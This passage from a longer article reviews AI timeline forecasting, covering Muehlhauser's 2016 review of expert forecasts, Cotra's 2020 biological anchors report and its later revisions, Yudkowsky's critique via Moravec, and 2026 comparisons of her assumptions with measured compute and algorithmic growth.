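- 5 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, from before 1971;
- 18 by a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, largely around mailing lists about radical future technology;
- 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012;
- 29 others.

These numbers add up to 75 rather than 65, probably because the 29 is a slip for 19. With 19 forecasts outside the first three groups, the total would be 65 and the three groups would cover 71% of the forecasts, which fits Muehlhauser's figure of about 70%. Overlap between the groups could also explain the extra ten, but if 29 of the 65 were outside the first three groups, those groups would cover only 55%.

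The sample is narrow with either number. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and one of the 1990s futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with contacts in a field such as machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included a leading mathematician and a historian, but he asked them about AI that matched humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which is less than HLMI requires. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, only 20 of his 37 interviewees gave full numerical answers. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2035.

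The result depends heavily on who made the forecasts. The table combines median dates from AI Impacts with an analysis by Armstrong that Grace published. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Median date in forecasts since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
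| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians for the "futurists" and "others" groups come from only six people each. But a collection with more AGI researchers and fewer other AI researchers would give an earlier date, even if nobody changed their mind.

People who volunteer a forecast may also differ from those who give one only when asked. AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, while the rest roughly matched. It put the overall difference at around a decade. Even a perfect survey of the field would be biased, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. In *AI Timelines*, AI Impacts judged that this selection effect makes experts' dates too early, apparently by decades.

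The collection is also a poor test of whether forecasts failed repeatedly, because most of its forecasts were too recent to have failed. When Armstrong and Sotala analysed the timelines in 2012, only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed, and most of those 15 forecasts were made before the winter of the late 1980s. The six earliest forecasts in the edited set, all from before 1980, look unusually optimistic. All six were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64. This fits Muehlhauser's account of a single early period of over-optimism, but six forecasts are a very small sample.

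### Always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 they labelled "non-expert".

However, these labels came from the spreadsheet mistake that Grace found. The column recorded how people made their predictions, not whether they were experts. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. After Armstrong divided the forecasters by field, 36% of all the forecasts put AI 10 to 25 years away. He still saw a clear preference for that range in every group except "others", though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

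Another theory is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly proposed this "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the life expectancy of the people who made 55 predictions and found that only 12 predictions (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, young forecasters would also give much longer timelines than old ones. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, so the theory is probably false.

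The joke about 20 years is harder to dismiss. Muehlhauser remarked that the median date had moved later by about a year per year, which means that AI stayed about the same distance away. AI Impacts similarly found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a forecast and the number of years it allowed for AI to arrive. However, most of the forecasts were made within 20 years of each other, so there was little time for a trend to appear.

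Forecasters can be reasonable even if their predicted date for AI keeps receding, though this may also suggest that they are ignoring what happens around them. Suppose someone thinks AI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough, with a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within 20 years is then about 50%. If ten years pass without a breakthrough and the person has no reason to change the 3.4%, their median date will again be 20 years away, and they could still be perfectly calibrated. The same pattern would appear if people said "20 years" because they had no idea.

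Muehlhauser suggested investigating the second possibility by collecting old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. If those predicted dates also moved back by about a year each year, forecasters may have a general habit of choosing dates that are a comfortable number of years away.

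## From the review to Cotra's biological anchors, 2016 to 2026

After the review, Muehlhauser looked at long-range forecasts on subjects other than AI. If forecasts made ten or more years ahead had usually come true, or had usually predicted events too early, that would be some guide to how far to trust forecasts of HLMI. He tried to check this in his 2019 study for Open Philanthropy, but the old forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely came with probabilities.

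Even when a forecast was precise, such as one from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, Muehlhauser usually had no simple alternative method to compare it with, and people can look very accurate if they predict only easy things. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known forecasting exercises had ever gone back to check the results. He commissioned a follow-up to an earlier large review of technology forecasts, but that was hard to learn from too. He therefore still couldn't tell whether AI researchers had forecast any worse than other people.

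The alternative was to collect better forecasts and wait to see how accurate they were. In 2019 the foundation commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's probabilities into one forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The 69 questions as a whole showed no sign of bias in either direction.

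A general correction for hype would therefore have made the benchmark forecasts worse. But the evidence is limited, because most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and because one measure of computing power was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

### How Cotra's method works

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a long draft forecast of transformative AI. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the draft did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

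Her method has four parts, which the research group Epoch AI summarised in 2022:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much computation a dollar will buy.
4. Project how much a developer will be willing to spend.

The first part is the hardest, and it draws on biology. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. To estimate how many a transformative model would take, she used six "anchors", each a different guess at how much computation it took to produce a human mind.

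Three of the anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Scott Alexander explained the arithmetic in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Running the model takes about 10^16 FLOP per second. At 10 FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network), it has about 10^15 parameters. Past machine-learning projects suggest that training it would take H × 10^30 FLOP, where H, the "horizon", is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon might be a second for guessing the next word of a text, and far longer for learning to run a research project. A horizon of 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours, gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 300 billion times what GPT-3 needed.

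The table shows all six anchors. Its last column shows how long Cotra thought better algorithms would take to halve the requirement. Those figures come from a passage of her report quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion Yudkowsky started in 2025.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight | FLOP needed in 2020 | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
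| Short horizon | Brain-like network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 15% | 10^32 | 3 years |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10^37 | 2 years |
| Evolution | All the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years |

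Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

For the medium-horizon anchor, a transformative model would therefore have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020. By 2040, algorithms would have improved about a thousandfold, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor, and the price of computation would have halved eight times. The model would then cost about $1.2 trillion, which is still too much. By 2050, after four more halvings, it would cost about $73 billion. Since 1% of US GDP was already more than $200 billion in 2020, a developer could afford the model at some point in the 2040s.

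Combining all the anchors gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought these probabilities were too high for the next few years, when something other than computation might hold AI back, and too low for the distant future, when someone might have found another way to build transformative AI.

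### A method Muehlhauser had distrusted

Cotra's announcement doesn't mention Muehlhauser's 2016 review, and there is no clear evidence that her report cites it. The review and the report both came from Open Philanthropy and address a common question. Cotra's work is linked more firmly to Karnofsky's, because she gave a probability for 2036 to test his 2016 claim of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

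In his study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser had put "very little weight" on forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Estimates of how much computation a brain does differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself in the wild. His most important objection was that progress in algorithms could matter a great deal and he saw no clear way to extrapolate it.

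Cotra's method addresses some of this. It counts the computation needed to train a mind as well as to run one, spreads probability over 13 orders of magnitude, and includes a separate term for algorithms. But Cotra still had to estimate the value of that term, and she wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

### From 2050 to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in 2020) and 60% by 2050.

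The most important change was in what Cotra thought a transformative model had to do. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would quickly produce AI that could do the rest. A model might learn this narrower job with a short horizon. She also gave more weight to the possibility that simply scaling up language models would work, and noted that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten, or about eight years of price falls at her assumed rate.

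In the older collections of forecasts, the median date moved about a year later each year, whereas Cotra's date moved ten years earlier in two years. She described pressures on her judgment in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

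### Had Moravec already tried this and failed?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky called this kind of forecast "the trick that never works". Much of the essay is an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, set in 1988. The fictional Moravec estimates that the brain does 10^13 operations per second, projects that supercomputers will reach that speed by about 2010, and concludes that strong AI will arrive around then.

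Yudkowsky replied that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. He argued that only the first can be read off a graph, and that the forecast fails if either of the others is unknown. He also pointed out that Cotra's date was 30 years away, which fits Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put AI 30 years away.

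The history is less damning than the dialogue suggests. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec projected from the trend that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. This implies a 10,000-fold fall in price in 20 years, or a halving about every 18 months. Both dates are for hardware. In the section on intelligent machines, Moravec predicts "human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028, and Yudkowsky's critics accuse him of wrongly treating the earlier date as Moravec's forecast for AI. Their reading of the book is better. Moravec thought progress depended on the computers that ordinary researchers could use, so he had little reason to expect AI as soon as one supercomputer was fast enough.

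Moravec's earlier work would have given Yudkowsky a better example. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) suggested that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a big enough computer in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about 20 years and the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected even that effort, and he moved the date for an affordable machine to 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose, from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^14 in his later book *Robot*, but faster hardware kept the date at about 2030.

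The supercomputer arrived early. Yudkowsky dates it to 2008, but according to Moravec, Virginia Tech built a machine in 2004 that passed 10^13 operations per second, for about $6 million. No human-level AI followed, so brain-scale hardware was not enough by itself. This is evidence against predicting the date of AI from the date of the hardware alone. It is weaker evidence against Cotra's forecast, because her medium-horizon anchor requires a training run that would take a machine of that speed about 100 trillion years.

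Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in December 2021. He argued that the report gives a rough upper limit: once someone can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably have built it that way or more cheaply. He thought the match with Platt's law was loose, and his own median was 40 years away. He also defended Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020, which he thought would look impressive if AI arrived at any time in the following few decades, because it was made decades ahead about a technology with no roadmap.

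That last defence depends on AI arriving when Karnofsky expected, which was the point in dispute. His argument about upper limits is stronger, but it makes the forecast less useful to anyone who needs to know how early AI might come.

### What went wrong with the inputs

By 2026 people could compare Cotra's assumptions with measurements. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) used a comparison by John Crox, based on data from Epoch AI. The comparison also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

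Effective compute, the total to compare, is the computation available for training multiplied by gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. The expected growth in computation below is implied by the expected growth in effective compute and the expected gains in algorithmic efficiency.

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation for training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
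| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. Algorithms account for a factor of about 65, and computation for the remaining factor of 3.5. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but had no such target for transformative AI. In frontier AI, the measured halving time is about seven and a half months. Even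 if she had used the paper's figure unchanged, she would have expected algorithmic efficiency to grow only 1.7-fold per year. Alexander explains that matching an old image classifier is an easy task with little room left for improvement, while frontier AI still has plenty.

The biological anchors turned out to matter much less. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. He also thought that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not come, since the scaling of deep learning had mostly continued. Some critics disagree, and count the recent practice of letting models use more computation on each answer as such a change. But the part of the model that failed is the one that Yudkowsky had said was hard to quantify and that Muehlhauser had seen no way to extrapolate.

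The report was also probably overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued for faster algorithmic progress and more weight on early dates. He also objected that Cotra had treated key rates as single numbers even though she was very unsure of them. A model that allowed for 3-fold growth as well as 1.3-fold growth would have given early dates a much higher probability.

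### Is 2050 too late?

Faster growth in the inputs makes Cotra's 2020 median look too late but doesn't prove it wrong. The forecast was about a model with the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and a very capable AI may take years to have that impact. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He suggests about 10 years for AI, which has spread faster so far. If AI able to do most jobs arrived in 2035, the economic transformation might come in about 2045. If another obstacle delayed that AI by a few years, 2050 would look about right.

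80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also argues that long timelines are still possible, citing AI's continuing difficulty with running a business. This is a reasonable defence of 2050 as a date for economic transformation, but a weaker one of Cotra's calculation, which estimated when a developer could afford to train the model and so left out the time businesses would take to adopt it.

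Cotra's own recent errors have been in the same direction. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities by how long the tasks they can complete take human experts. In January 2026 she made forecasts for the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

In 2025, Yudkowsky complained that a late forecast, with a median of 30 years, and a low estimate of the danger had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding and crowded out people who were more worried. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week, just as others start heading for the lifeboats.

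A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by the foundation agreed that "~30 year median timelines" fairly summarised the foundation's view in about 2020. But he and others replied that the date had made little difference to grants, because staff thought they could do the most good in cases where AI came soon. One of them cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which used the chance of transformative AI within 20 years to justify giving AI risk high priority, though not to justify including it among the foundation's causes. The post supports their account of the foundation's stated reasons, but it can't show whether researchers adjusted their views to suit a funder, as Yudkowsky suspected.

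Another participant doubted that Yudkowsky had forecast any better. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet, which he called not very serious, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. The participant thought Cotra's forecast would prove closer than Yudkowsky's if AI capable of replacing humanity came after 2037, and gave a 55% chance that it would come sooner.

### Muehlhauser's own forecasts

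In his 2015 study, Muehlhauser "confidently" predicted that there would be no HLMI within 10 years, and he gave a 70% chance that it would take between 10 and 120 years.

The first was right. His definition requires a machine that can do 95% of occupations as well as the median worker, and none could by the end of 2025, or a year later. Even in programming, where AI is especially strong, full automation was still a forecast in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date was for an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Later that year, AI Futures Project said its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

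This success is only modest evidence of skill, since few people in 2015 expected HLMI by 2025. It also isn't clear how confident he was. His 70% range left a 30% chance of dates outside it, and if he split that equally between earlier and later dates, he gave HLMI a 15% chance of arriving within 10 years.

The range runs from 2025 to 2135. HLMI did not arrive before 2025, which is consistent with the range, but one range can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. The range is also so wide that it would count as correct whether HLMI arrived in 2030 or 2130.
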